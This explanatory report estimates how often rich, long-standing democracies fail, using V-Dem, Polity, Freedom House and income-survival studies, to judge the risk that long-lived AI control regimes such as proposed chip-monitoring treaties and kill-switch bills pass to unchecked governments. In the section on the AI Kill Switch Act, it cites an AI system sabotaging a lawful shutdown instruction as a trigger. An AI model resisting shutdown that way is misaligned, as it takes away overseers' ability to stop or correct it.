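# How often rich, established democracies break down, and what long-lived AI controls should assume

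## Why the lifetime of a democracy matters for AI controls

An AI control regime is a lasting set of state powers to license, inspect, restrict or shut down advanced AI or the computing it needs. Researchers and legislators proposed several such regimes in 2025 and 2026, mostly because they fear that AI systems more capable than people could escape human control. Some proposals have no end date, and one group of designers discusses controls lasting decades. Because democracies change governments every few years, many governments will control such a long-lived regime in turn, and its designers cannot know who will lead most of them.

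Some of those later governments may face no court, legislature or press able to stop them. A control regime's inheritance risk is the chance that it will at some point come under a government without effective checks. Estimating this risk requires knowing how often rich, long-standing democracies fail, which political scientists were studying long before anyone proposed to license AI.

### What the proposals would create, and for how long

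The most far-reaching design is a draft treaty between the United States and China, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. The treaty would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). GPT-4 was the first model to exceed ten times that amount. To verify the ban, states would locate existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Any cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent, about $500,000 of hardware at 2025 prices, would have to move into a monitored facility.

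The treaty would also restrict research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train, and each country would need a domestic agency to punish violations. Inspectors might interview researchers, monitor where they work and serve as auditors inside high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough that states could keep track of many of them.

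Article XV gives the treaty "unlimited duration". Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last potentially decades, and they warn that five years might not be enough. They would lift the restrictions only under demanding conditions, such as years of success in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists a review conference every three years, but amendments need the consensus of an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China. A country may leave on 12 months' notice, during which it must give up its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, or make them permanently unusable.

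Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a domestic bill with similar aims in September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes a cabinet-level agency that would monitor the most advanced AI systems at every stage and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who break the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. Developers would have to submit plans before building and obtain final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The ban would be permanent, while a pause on other advanced AI development would end once a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sanders's office. Because the ban would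 be permanent, the agency enforcing it presumably would be too.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, is narrower. It applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Those companies would have to keep the technical means to cut off users or shut a system down. If the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that a serious incident had occurred, such as an AI system sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction, the Secretary could order the company to use those means. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stand in the meantime, and the request would count as refused if the Secretary didn't respond within five days. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals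 court. The bill has no expiry clause, so the power would last until Congress repealed it.

Some proposed controls would expire unless renewed. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers of the largest AI systems to submit them to federal testing before release. Developers would also have to hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on request. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. But the bill would also require the Secretary of Energy to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, covering licensing requirements and continuous monitoring of AI hardware.

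Other short-term measures are also meant to lead to longer ones. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a cap on the computing power that AI companies devote to making models more capable. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration of AI progress by about a year, and they want that year used to build a "more durable policy regime", with MIRI's treaty as one candidate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest that domestic rules could come first and grow into international coordination. Rules written as temporary measures may therefore become the basis for lasting ones.

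### How powers pass from one government to the next

Laws of this kind attach powers to an office. The Kill Switch Act gives the shutdown power to "the Secretary", so each new secretary would hold it from the first day without a new vote in Congress on the power itself. Each new government also inherits what earlier ones built, including trained inspectors, registers of chips, files on researchers, and precedents for how far an order may go. Controls that last thirty years will span seven or eight US presidential elections.

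Repeal is a weak protection because a president who wants to keep the powers can veto it, and Congress then needs two-thirds of both houses to override the veto. If the powers have an expiry date, that president must instead find majorities in Congress to renew them. The U.S. Senate bill from Hawley and Blumenthal has an expiry date, and it lets a new definition of the systems it covers take effect only if Congress approves it by joint resolution. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary would update the definitions of covered companies and technologies every year by rule, so a later administration could widen the law's reach without Congress's approval.

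Most of the safeguards in these texts depend on institutions that an unchecked government would already have weakened. An appeal to a federal court protects a company only if the judges are independent and the executive obeys them, and a report to Congress matters only if Congress is willing to act on it. Under the Kill Switch Act, after determining that an incident has occurred, the Secretary could order a company to suspend accounts that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law. A careful government might use this power against a hacking group, but a government without checks could use it against an opposition campaign that relies on AI for its daily work. The order must be proportionate to the incident, but the same courts would have to enforce that limit.

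Scher and colleagues concede that centralized AI infrastructure, monitored training runs and tracked researchers could all serve authoritarian abuse. Their reply is comparative. Without a halt, they argue, somewhere between one and ten people would control the first superintelligence, with minimal public oversight, and that would concentrate power far more than any inspection agency could. They add that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, controls exports and inspects nuclear facilities, and that narrow authority, transparency and multilateral control would reduce the danger. Even if the comparison holds, a designer still needs to know how likely a bad inheritor is before deciding how much effectiveness to give up for safeguards. (China is already an autocracy, so for one of the treaty's two founding parties the question of inheritance is settled on the first day.)

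### Kinds of government, and how democracies decline

Much of the vocabulary for answering that question comes from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg that collects ratings from thousands of scholars and other country experts. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses V-Dem's data to sort countries into four types, and the examples here follow its classification for the end of 2025.

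- A **liberal democracy** has free and fair elections and also effective courts, legislature and civil liberties that limit the executive. Japan is one.
- An **electoral democracy** has free and fair elections but weaker limits on the executive, as in Brazil.
- An **electoral autocracy** holds multiparty elections that are not free and fair, as in Türkiye.
- A **closed autocracy** holds no multiparty elections for its national leadership, as in Saudi Arabia.

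V-Dem also scores each country from 0 to 1 on its Liberal Democracy Index, which combines the quality of elections with limits on the executive.

Democratic breakdown means that a democracy becomes an autocracy by a stated measure. For example, Norway's democracy broke down in 1940, when Germany invaded. Backsliding means that a democracy becomes substantially less democratic, whether or not it ends in breakdown. Israel, for example, dropped from liberal to electoral democracy in 2023 and was still a democracy two years later. V-Dem's term, autocratization, is broader than either because it also covers autocracies that become harsher.

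### Two routes to an unchecked government

A government without checks can gain AI controls by overthrowing the democracy that built them. Soldiers remove the elected government, a foreign army invades or a faction wins a civil war, and the new rulers take over the ministries, including the AI controls they hold. Voters can also lawfully elect a leader who then removes the checks, perhaps by packing the courts, sidelining the legislature and making the next election unfair. If that leader goes on to end democracy, political scientists call this an incumbent takeover.

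Coups and takeovers by elected incumbents have both ended many democracies. Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, sorted past breakdowns by how they happened, and the balance depends on the dataset. In Polity, which starts in the early 1800s, coups account for 44 percent of breakdowns and incumbents for 49 percent. In the Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy, which covers a similar period, coups account for 51 percent and incumbents for 39. In the ratings of Freedom House, an American NGO, which start only in 1972, incumbents account for 76 percent and coups for 23. Some of the gap in the Freedom House figures may come from a looser definition of breakdown, because Treisman counted every country that lost its "free" rating, and a country can lose it without becoming an outright autocracy. In all three datasets, coups have become rarer, and elected incumbents now end democracies more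 often than soldiers do. Treisman attributes the change to the fall in coups and sees no historically unusual wave of incumbent takeovers.

For someone designing AI controls, the difference matters largely because a coup is easier to recognize. It happens on a particular day, and officials, judges and foreign partners can see that the lawful government has gone. An agency could in principle hold standing instructions for that day, such as disabling its own shutdown system. An elected leader takes office with a full legal right to the powers, and at that point nothing has gone wrong. The checks weaken over months or years, often through steps that look defensible one at a time, and the leader may use the AI controls to weaken them further. This makes an emergency plan hard to write, because no single event clearly shows when to use it.

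An elected leader may also weaken the checks on AI controls without causing democracy to break down. Elections can stay free while the courts and legislature lose the ability to block a shutdown order or a politically motivated inspection. A dataset of breakdowns would not count this case, even though the kind of leader the designers feared would already be in charge of the controls. The rate of breakdown is therefore only a starting point for estimating the risk that such a leader inherits them.

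### From past cases to a risk over thirty years

A base rate is how often an event has happened in a defined group of comparable cases. Analysts use it as a first estimate before they look at case-specific evidence. If democracies of a certain kind failed 10 times in 2,000 country-years, where a country-year is one country observed for one year, the base rate is one failure per 200 country-years. The group of cases is called the reference class, and the base rate depends heavily on which cases it includes. A class of all democracies since 1900 would mix the United States with poor republics that were only months old when they fell.

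The annual hazard is the probability that a democracy which has survived until this year fails this year. Cumulative risk is the probability of at least one failure over a given period. A constant annual hazard of 0.1 percent gives a cumulative risk of about 3 percent over 30 years, while a constant hazard of 1 percent gives about 26 percent. Two forecasters who both expect democracy in the United States to survive next year can therefore still disagree widely about the risk that it fails during a 30-year control regime.

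### The dispute over the United States

Forecasters and democracy experts differ widely about the United States. Treisman used the historical record to estimate the chance that particular countries would revert to autocracy, and found it "extremely low" for the United States, because democracy has so rarely broken down in rich countries with a long democratic past. In statistical models, the yearly risk of a US breakdown is below one in a thousand. Treisman thinks alarm about a global slide into autocracy is exaggerated, and finds little evidence that falling public support for democracy or eroding norms among politicians brought down democracies in the past.

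Many experts on democracy think US democracy is already severely damaged. Nord and colleagues no longer class the United States as a liberal democracy, a status it had held for over 50 years. They call the speed of its decline unprecedented in modern history, but find that its elections remain largely unaffected so far.

These positions overlap more than the tone of the debate suggests, since a country can lose many of the limits on its executive without becoming an autocracy. The remaining disagreement is about whether the past is still a guide. Treisman acknowledges that such forecasts hold only if existing trends and mechanisms persist. The low estimates still hold if wealth and age keep protecting a democracy after its legislature and courts have begun to weaken. But wealth and age may have protected democracies mainly by keeping those institutions strong, in which case the record of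 rich democracies with working checks is a poor guide to one that is losing them.

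## Choosing what counts as failure and which dataset to count with

A democracy can lose a great deal before its elections become unfair, so anyone counting failures has to decide first what a failure is. V-Dem's data contain a marker for each of four events an analyst might choose. The examples come from Nord and colleagues.

| Event | Marker in V-Dem's data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A substantial decline begins | An episode of autocratization starts | Italy, new to V-Dem's list in 2025 |
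| The country loses liberal-democracy status | It moves from liberal to electoral democracy | Israel in 2023 |
| Elections stop being fair | It becomes an electoral autocracy | Hungary, in this category at the end of 2025 |
| Elections stop mattering | It becomes a closed autocracy | Bangladesh in 2025, already an autocracy before |

A coup or an invasion can take a country through several of these events in a few weeks. According to V-Dem's statement on its 2026 data, the largest one-year fall in any country's Liberal Democracy Index score since 1789 was 0.49, in the Netherlands in 1940.

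### The event that matters for AI controls

Studies of how long democracies survive usually count breakdown as failure. When an incumbent leader causes the breakdown, it is the point where elections stop being fair. Someone worried about the misuse of AI powers needs a measure that detects failure earlier, because a leader can escape the control of the courts and the legislature while elections are still fair.

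Fair elections still limit the damage, since voters can remove the leader within a few years and the next government can investigate. But a few years is a long time for an opposition group that has lost its AI accounts, and a leader who expects to lose has a reason to use the powers before the vote.

Loss of liberal-democracy status is the closest standard marker for this situation, but it is too broad. The liberal category also depends on civil liberties and the rule of law, so a country can drop out of it while its courts still stop unlawful orders. V-Dem's separate scores for how far the legislature and the courts constrain the executive fit the question better, but they have no standard cut-off below which a check counts as gone. An analyst who picks a cut-off after looking at the data can produce almost any failure rate.

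It therefore makes sense to count both breakdowns and losses of liberal status. The rate of breakdowns gives a floor for inheritance risk, because a government that has ended fair elections has almost always escaped its other checks too. The rate of losses of liberal status gives a rough ceiling. The estimated hazard is higher for milder events, so a figure for "democratic failure" means little unless readers know which event it counts.

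### How V-Dem turns expert opinions into categories

V-Dem asks its experts narrow questions, such as how much violence accompanied an election or how often journalists face harassment, rather than asking them to rate democracy as a whole. The experts choose from a scale of worded answers. The lowest answer to whether an election was free and fair is that the official results had little or nothing to do with the will of the people. The highest allows for some human error and logistical trouble, but only if it was mostly unintentional and made no real difference. Five or more experts typically answer each question for each country.

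A statistical model then combines the answers. It estimates how strict and reliable each expert is, gives less weight to those whose ratings move against their colleagues', and produces a best estimate with a range of uncertainty. *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, 2024) describes how V-Dem builds these estimates into its Electoral Democracy Index, which also runs from 0 to 1. The index has five parts: the share of citizens who can vote, whether voters choose the officials who govern, freedom of association, freedom of expression, and clean elections. V-Dem combines the parts once by adding and once by multiplying, then averages the two results. The multiplication is included so that strength in one part, such as a free press, can't fully make up for weakness in another, such as rigged elections.

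The Liberal Democracy Index adds checks by the legislature and the courts, the rule of law and civil liberties to what the electoral index measures. None of the electoral index's five parts measures whether courts or legislators can stop the executive, so a leader can escape their control with little effect on the score. V-Dem also rates election items only in election years, which makes the electoral index even slower to reflect change. In 2025 the United States fell 0.18 on the liberal index but only 0.10 on the electoral one.

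V-Dem sorts countries into its four regime types by applying cut-offs to the same data. To count as a democracy, a country needs multiparty elections that experts rate as reasonably free and fair, and a score above 0.5 on the Electoral Democracy Index. Some countries lie so close to the line that measurement error could put them on either side. Nord and colleagues place 13 democracies and 8 autocracies in this "grey zone". They count 87 democracies at the end of 2025, but the actual number could be anywhere from 74 to 95.

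Rich, old democracies are rarely near that line, and none of the grey-zone countries is in Western Europe or North America. The border between liberal and electoral democracy also has uncertain cases, which matter more when counting losses of liberal status. V-Dem recalculates every past score each year, so a new version can add events to the record or remove them.

### Polity, Freedom House and the Lexical Index

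The Center for Systemic Peace's Polity dataset scores countries from -10 to +10. Coders rate a country's democratic and autocratic features separately, based on how leaders gain office, how far other institutions constrain them and how open political competition is. The Polity score is the democratic rating minus the autocratic one, and a country counts as a democracy at +6 or above.

Polity's scores for the United States show how much a count can depend on one coding decision. After the 2016 election, the Center lowered the US score from +10 to +8 because it judged that political competition had become factional. The score fell to +7 in 2019 and to +5 in 2020, below the line for democracy, and was back at +8 by 2021. A program that counts every crossing of that line would record that American democracy ended in 2020 and returned a year later.

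Little and Meng (2024) argue in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* that these scores are implausible. Even the +8 was lower than the US scores from before women could vote and from the Jim Crow era, when Southern states kept most Black citizens from voting. The +5 gave the United States the same score as Somalia and Haiti. The Center responds that it codes political practice rather than promises, and it lists the events of January 6, 2021 as an attempted coup. But political practice under Jim Crow was also far from democratic, so the standard seems to have changed over time.

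The Center has since scored the United States at 0 from January 2025, when it recorded a "Presidential Coup". The Center lost its US government funding in 2020, and Polity's downloadable data stop in 2018, so studies that use the public file include none of these later changes. Breakdowns are so rare among rich, old democracies that counting even one of these changes as a breakdown could noticeably raise the base rate.

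Freedom House also relies on analysts, but they agree on a country's scores through discussion instead of combining separate ratings with a statistical model. Its *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) gives each country 0 to 4 points on each of 25 indicators, for up to 40 points on political rights and 60 on civil liberties. The two totals count equally in deciding whether a country is "free", "partly free" or "not free", so a country can lose its "free" status through worsening civil liberties alone.

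Freedom House has a separate label, "electoral democracy", which is closer to the line between democracy and autocracy. The label requires at least 7 points for the electoral process, 20 for political rights overall and 30 for civil liberties, according to Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026 Methodology Questions* (2026). Freedom House added the civil liberties requirement in the 2018 edition, so a count that spans that year mixes two definitions.

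The Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy needs the least judgment of the four. It applies yes-or-no conditions in a fixed order, starting with whether a country holds elections and later including whether several parties compete, whether the opposition has a real chance of winning, and whether all adult men and women can vote. A country's score depends on how many conditions it meets before the first one it fails. This makes the index good for counting breakdowns over two centuries but poor at detecting weakened checks, since a country would keep its score if its leader defied the courts while keeping elections competitive.

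### V-Dem's rule for dating a decline

V-Dem's researchers also identify episodes, which are continuous periods of decline or improvement that pass a set size. *Episodes of Regime Transformation Dataset (v2.0) Codebook* (Edgell, Maerz and colleagues, 2020) defines them using the Electoral Democracy Index. An episode of decline must begin with a fall of at least 0.01 in one year and reach a total fall of at least 0.10. The years in between don't each need a fall of 0.01.

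An episode closes if the score rises by at least 0.03 in a single year, if it gradually regains 0.10 within five years, or if five years pass without another fall of at least 0.01. Its final year is the last one with a fall of at least 0.01. The example below uses an invented country.

| Year | Score | Change | Total fall so far | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | – | – | Starting point |
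| 1 | 0.84 | -0.02 | 0.02 | A possible episode opens |
| 2 | 0.81 | -0.03 | 0.05 | It continues |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.05 | A pause doesn't end it |
| 4 | 0.82 | +0.01 | 0.04 | The rise is too small to end it |
| 5 | 0.77 | -0.05 | 0.09 | Still short of 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.74 | -0.03 | 0.12 | The episode now counts |
| 7 | 0.78 | +0.04 | – | The rise ends it, with year 6 as the last year |

The dataset would record one episode, from year 1 to year 6. An analyst working in year 5 would have found no episode, although the decline was already four years old, so counts of recent episodes are always provisional. At 0.74 the country is still comfortably a democracy, so it has backslid without breaking down. We can't tell from the series whether its courts still work.

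Small differences can also determine whether a decline counts as an episode. If the rise in year 4 had been 0.03, with the later falls unchanged, it would have split the decline into falls of 0.05 and 0.08. Neither would have been large enough to count, even though the country would have been 0.10 below where it began by the end of year 6. A steady loss of 0.009 a year would never open an episode, even though it would add up to 0.18 after 20 years.

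Edgell and colleagues count a breakdown at once when a democracy becomes a closed autocracy. When a democracy becomes an electoral autocracy, they count a breakdown only after it has held a national election under the new conditions or stayed autocratic for five years. This rule keeps short dips and measurement noise out of the total, but some real breakdowns appear in the data late.

### Have the experts become too pessimistic?

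Little and Meng suspect that experts in general, not just Polity's, have become harsher judges, and they looked for signs of decline that need little interpretation. They reasoned that if leaders around the world were successfully undermining democracy, incumbents should be winning more often. But ruling parties have lost elections at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s, and winners' shares of votes and seats have, if anything, shrunk.

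The data on term limits are similar. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached the end of their last permitted term 234 times. They seriously tried to stay on in 60 of those cases and succeeded in 34, with no clear trend. Every attempt took place in an authoritarian or hybrid regime. The evidence on the press was mixed, because the number of journalists in jail rose but killings of journalists fell after about 2008.

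Little and Meng combined twelve indicators into an index that has mostly continued to rise slowly since 2000, while the expert-based scores have slipped. The gap may exist because experts now read far more about backsliding, and because many live in the United States and worry about their own country. V-Dem's model can correct for one expert being stricter than another, but it assumes that each expert's standards stay constant over time. Another possible explanation is that leaders have switched to subtler methods that only experts notice. Little and Meng find this less convincing, because subtle methods that worked should still produce more victories for incumbents. They accept that backsliding has happened in Hungary and Venezuela, and conclude only that the evidence for a massive global decline is too weak.

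Knutsen and colleagues, ten scholars who work with V-Dem, replied that the index doesn't measure democracy. It gives China a perfect score from 1982 to 2017, because only four of the twelve indicators cover China and all four are easy to satisfy on paper. Turkey gets its highest score in 1980, the year of a military coup. Little and Meng had warned against using their index to judge individual countries, but errors this large make the average hard to trust too. Data are also missing more often where V-Dem records a decline, which biases the index against finding declines.

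The V-Dem group also checked whether pessimism among its experts was lowering its ratings. General pessimism should have lowered most countries' scores, but between 2012 and 2022, 32 countries clearly fell on the Electoral Democracy Index, 11 clearly rose, and more than 100 showed no clear change. Pessimistic experts might also have lowered their earlier ratings, which V-Dem allows. Fewer than 1.4 percent of experts revised their scores on any given item, and the revisions didn't lean toward pessimism.

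These tests make a large bias less likely but don't rule it out. An expert could apply a stricter standard to new years and leave old ratings unchanged. Knutsen and colleagues concede that their model probably couldn't correct the scores if all of a country's experts became stricter at once.

Later work has narrowed the disagreement. In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues (2024) used observable facts to predict what the established indices should show. They found backsliding, but it began later and was milder than some of the original indices suggest. Freedom House's scores differed most from the observable record. They conclude that the average level of democracy has fallen modestly at most. Two of the four researchers, John Gerring and Daniel Pemstein, also signed the V-Dem reply.

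*Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) tested the pessimism theory with an experiment on 334 V-Dem experts, 88 percent of whom thought democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. About half of the experts, chosen at random, answered a question about the world before questions about their own country. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), this group put their own country's democratic trend at 0.31, against 0.35 for the rest, a gap that could easily be chance. The order did matter for restaurant quality, which the survey included as a topic unrelated to democracy. Thinking about the world first lowered the average answer from 0.71 to 0.63.

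V-Dem researchers ran the study themselves, and placing a question earlier in a survey is a weak substitute for ten years of alarming news. Their comparison of experts' opinions with the ratings those experts had actually given is more useful. Replacing the real, mostly pessimistic pool of experts with an equally optimistic one would shift the predicted change in ratings by only about three percent of the scale. A bias of that size might push a borderline country past the 0.10 threshold for an episode, but it is far too small to get a healthy democracy rated as an autocracy.

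Using AI models to rate democracies hasn't been an easy fix. *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* (2025) describes a test in which one model consistently rated democracy too low and another rated it too high in almost every case.

The dispute affects a base rate most when the chosen event is mild. If experts have grown stricter, the data will show too many episodes and too many losses of liberal status in recent decades compared with earlier ones. Breakdowns are safer to count because the evidence for them, such as a cancelled election or a banned opposition, usually needs less interpretation. But Little and Meng's indicators can't show how often executives evade the checks on their power. Most of the indicators concern elections, and those on executive power cover constitutional rules on term limits, succession and dismissal, not whether a president obeys a court.

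Comparing datasets offers some protection. In a 2023 talk, summarized in Stanford University's *The Global Democratic Decline Revisited*, Treisman pointed out that V-Dem and Freedom House had downgraded different sets of countries. An analyst can treat events that appear in several datasets as firm and use those that appear in only one to widen the estimate's range.

### Counting countries rather than people

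Even with V-Dem's scores, the size of the global decline depends on how one averages them. The unweighted average of the Liberal Democracy Index has fallen 10 percent from its 2012 peak, to its 1995 level. When countries are weighted by population, the average has fallen 30 percent from its 2003 peak, to its 1978 level. The weighted decline is larger because scores have dropped in large countries, above all India, while many small countries have held steady.

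Nord and colleagues prefer the population-weighted figure because democracy means rule by the people, so it matters how many people enjoy it. The figure fairly describes the average person's experience, but Little and Meng found that the weighted trend depends heavily on how experts score India and China.

A base rate counts each country-year as one trial, whatever the country's size. Suppose 25 democracies with a combined population of one billion are observed for 40 years, and one of them fails in the final year. That is one failure in 1,000 country-years, or 0.1 percent a year. Weighted by population, the rate would be 0.75 percent if the failed country had 300 million people and about 0.01 percent if it had five million, a 60-fold difference due only to the failed country's size.

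An unweighted global average isn't a base rate either. It measures the average level of democracy, so gains in one country can hide a breakdown in another. But it does weight each country equally, as a count of failures must. A large country's failure may do far more harm, especially if that country controls most of the world's advanced chips, and a designer should include that in the estimate of damage rather than in the probability.

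## Counting past breakdowns in rich and old democracies

The best-known count of democratic breakdowns found none in rich countries. *Modernization* (Przeworski and Limongi 1997) followed 135 countries from about 1950 to 1990 and classed each as a democracy or a dictatorship in every year. A democracy had to fill its legislature and its chief executive's office through contested elections that the opposition had some chance of winning. The study left out six countries that drew at least half their income from oil. Its data contain 1,611 country-years of democracy, during which 39 democracies fell.

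The table groups those country-years by income per head in the previous year, in 1985 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries. The expected lifetime, which is one divided by the annual hazard, is how long a democracy would last on average if its country stayed in the same income band.

| Income per head | Country-years of democracy | Breakdowns | Annual hazard | Expected lifetime |
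|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | 72 | 9 | 12.5% | 8 years |
| $1,001–2,000 | 245 | 14 | 5.7% | 18 years |
| $2,001–3,000 | 184 | 7 | 3.8% | 26 years |
| $3,001–4,000 | 150 | 5 | 3.3% | 30 years |
| $4,001–5,000 | 107 | 2 | 1.9% | 54 years |
| $5,001–6,000 | 113 | 1 | 0.9% | 113 years |
| $6,001–7,000 | 121 | 1 | 0.8% | 121 years |
| Over $7,000 | 619 | 0 | 0% | No estimate |

The richest country to lose its democracy was Argentina, where the army took power in 1976. Its income the year before was $6,055 per head, which became a famous threshold. Thirty-two democracies spent a total of 736 years above it without a breakdown, while 39 of the 69 democracies observed below it fell. Przeworski and Limongi concluded that democracies above the threshold "could expect to last forever". They and two co-authors repeated the finding in *Democracy and Development* (2000). US income per head was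 about $18,000 in 1990, three times the threshold.

This method probably detects sudden failures better than slow ones. Przeworski and Limongi counted a democracy as ended when there was a coup, or when incumbents unconstitutionally closed the legislature and rewrote the rules in their own favor. An elected leader who kept the legislature open while making each election a little less fair would have been harder to classify.

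### How far the record has moved

Treisman repeated the search with newer data. Leaving out foreign occupations, he found no breakdown at an income above about $26,000 per head, and none in a democracy that had lasted more than 52 years. Which democracy was the richest or oldest to break down depends on the dataset and on what it counts as a breakdown.

| Event counted | Highest income at failure | Longest-lived democracy to fail |
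|---|---|---|
| Falls below Polity's line for democracy | Malaysia 2014, $22,000 | Greece 1915, 52 years |
| Stops being a democracy in V-Dem | Hungary 2018, $26,000 | India 2019, 43 years |
| Loses liberal status in V-Dem | Poland 2016, $25,000 | Portugal 2020, 44 years |
| Loses Freedom House's "free" rating | Hungary 2018, $26,000 | Left out, as ratings start in the 1970s |
| Fails in the Lexical Index | Turkey 2018, $19,000 | Venezuela 2008, 51 years |

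So far, no democracy that was both rich and old has broken down. Hungary was fairly rich when its democracy failed, but it had been democratic only since the end of communism. Greece had a long democratic record when its democracy failed in 1915, but its income was far below that of a modern rich country.

That zero depends on excluding Polity's 2020 score for the United States, which was below the line for democracy. Treisman rejects the score as inconsistent with Polity's own criteria and past practice. If he had accepted it, the United States would have broken both records by a wide margin, with an income of about $55,000 and more than two centuries as a democracy in Polity's data.

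The United States has since lost its liberal status after more than 50 years, breaking both previous records for such a loss. Chile, Slovenia, Portugal and the Czech Republic lost theirs in 2019 or 2020. Wealth and age therefore seem to protect a country's elections much better than they protect the other limits on its government.

*Why Democracies Survive* (Brownlee and Miao, 2022) uses a longer record, covering 5,563 country-years from 1920 to 2019 and 235 unbroken periods of democracy that lasted at least three years. It mainly uses the Lexical Index to identify democracies, and it excludes income from oil. It estimates that an average present-day democracy's chance of surviving for 20 years is slightly better than one in three at an income of $1,000 per head, 60 percent at $5,000, 75 percent at $10,000 and 97 percent at $20,000. These chances correspond to annual breakdown risks of roughly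 5, 2.5, 1.4 and 0.15 percent.

Brownlee and Miao also checked whether democracies had continued to survive above Argentina's 1975 income. Between 2000 and 2019, almost three-quarters of breakdowns happened in countries with less than half that income. Brownlee and Miao name only two above it, in Turkey and in the Maldives, a small island state. Przeworski, interviewed by Gultasli in *Professor Przeworski* in 2026, instead said that only Thailand had since lost its democracy at a slightly higher income than Argentina's. Brownlee and Miao put Thailand's 2014 coup just below Argentina's level. Whichever list is right, breakdowns above that level have been rare, but the original claim that they never happen no longer holds.

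The rise from $6,055 to $26,000 looks larger than it is because the first figure is in 1985 dollars and the second is in 2011 dollars. Brownlee and Miao calculate that Turkey in 2016 was 70 percent richer than Argentina was in 1975, or 23 percent richer if incomes aren't adjusted for differences in price levels. Hungary was over a third richer than Turkey in 2018. In real terms, the income record has perhaps doubled.

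### The hard cases

Writers who fear for today's democracies often cite a few past failures. The table compares each country's income with Argentina's in 1975. The German figure is a guess, because Przeworski and Limongi had to project backwards from 1950s incomes.

| Case | Income compared with Argentina in 1975 | Age of the democracy | Manner of failure | Datasets that count it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
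| Germany 1933 | About a quarter | 14 years | Incumbent takeover | Polity, Lexical Index |
| Chile 1973 | About two-thirds | Dated from the 1930s | Coup | Polity, Freedom House, Lexical Index |
| Uruguay 1973 | About two-thirds | Dated from the 1930s | Disputed | Lexical Index; Polity dates it to 1971 |
| Argentina 1976 | The same | 3 years | Coup | Polity, Lexical Index; Freedom House withdrew "free" status in 1974 |
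| Venezuela 2008 | Uncertain because of oil | 51 years | Incumbent takeover | Lexical Index; Freedom House withdrew "free" status in 1999 |
| Thailand 2014 | About the same | Under 10 years | Coup | Lexical Index |
| Turkey 2018 | 1.2 to 1.7 times as high | Under 40 years | Incumbent takeover | Lexical Index; some accounts date it to 2016 |

Germany is the most famous of these cases but one of the least relevant to rich, old democracies. Its economy was developed for its time, but the country was poor by later standards and had been a democracy for only 14 years.

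Argentina was much richer, but its democracy was only three years old and had few defenders. Its earlier democracies had broken down in 1930, 1951, 1962 and 1966 (Mainwaring 2023, *Democratic Breakdown in Argentina, 1976*). By 1975 prices were rising at an annualized rate of about 3,500 percent, left-wing guerrillas and state-funded death squads were killing people, and only one major party firmly supported democracy. Mainwaring argues that choices by parties, soldiers and presidents decide whether a democracy survives, and that income and inequality only loosely limit those choices. On this view, we can learn little from Argentina's $6,055 about the income below which democracies are at risk, since a democracy could have been stable at the same income.

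Chile and Uruguay are more troubling. Both had been democracies for decades and had middling incomes. Uruguay is hard to classify because its elected president closed parliament with the army's support. The Lexical Index records an incumbent takeover, while Treisman describes it as a military coup.

Of the seven, Venezuela comes closest to a rich, old democracy that failed. Its democracy had lasted 51 years when the Lexical Index recorded the breakdown. Its income per person was below $19,000 in 2011 dollars, since Turkey had the highest income of any breakdown in that dataset, and much of Venezuela's income came from oil. Brownlee and Miao treat oil wealth separately because they expect it to affect politics differently from industrial wealth. That is reasonable, but it also excludes Venezuela, which is an awkward case. An analyst estimating the risk for a country with large oil revenues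 should include it.

Many of the failures at fairly high incomes happened in Latin America. Of the four breakdowns above $4,000 in the 1950–1990 data, three were in Argentina and one was in Uruguay. *Level of Development and Democracy*, a study of Latin America from 1945 to 1996, found that income only modestly affected the likelihood of democracy there. Perhaps something about the region made its democracies unusually fragile. But if one region can be an exception for reasons nobody had measured beforehand, another group of countries could become one later.

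### Democracies ended by invasion

Old democracies held up well between the world wars until foreign armies invaded. *The Real Lessons of the Interwar Years* (Cornell, Møller and Skaaning, 2017) counts 44 periods of democracy between 1918 and 1939, of which 27 ended in breakdown. Among European countries and former British settler colonies, twelve had at least ten years of democratic experience before the First World War. All twelve were still democracies in 1939, despite mass unemployment and the rise of fascism. Of the fifteen countries in the same group without that experience, twelve lost their democracies.

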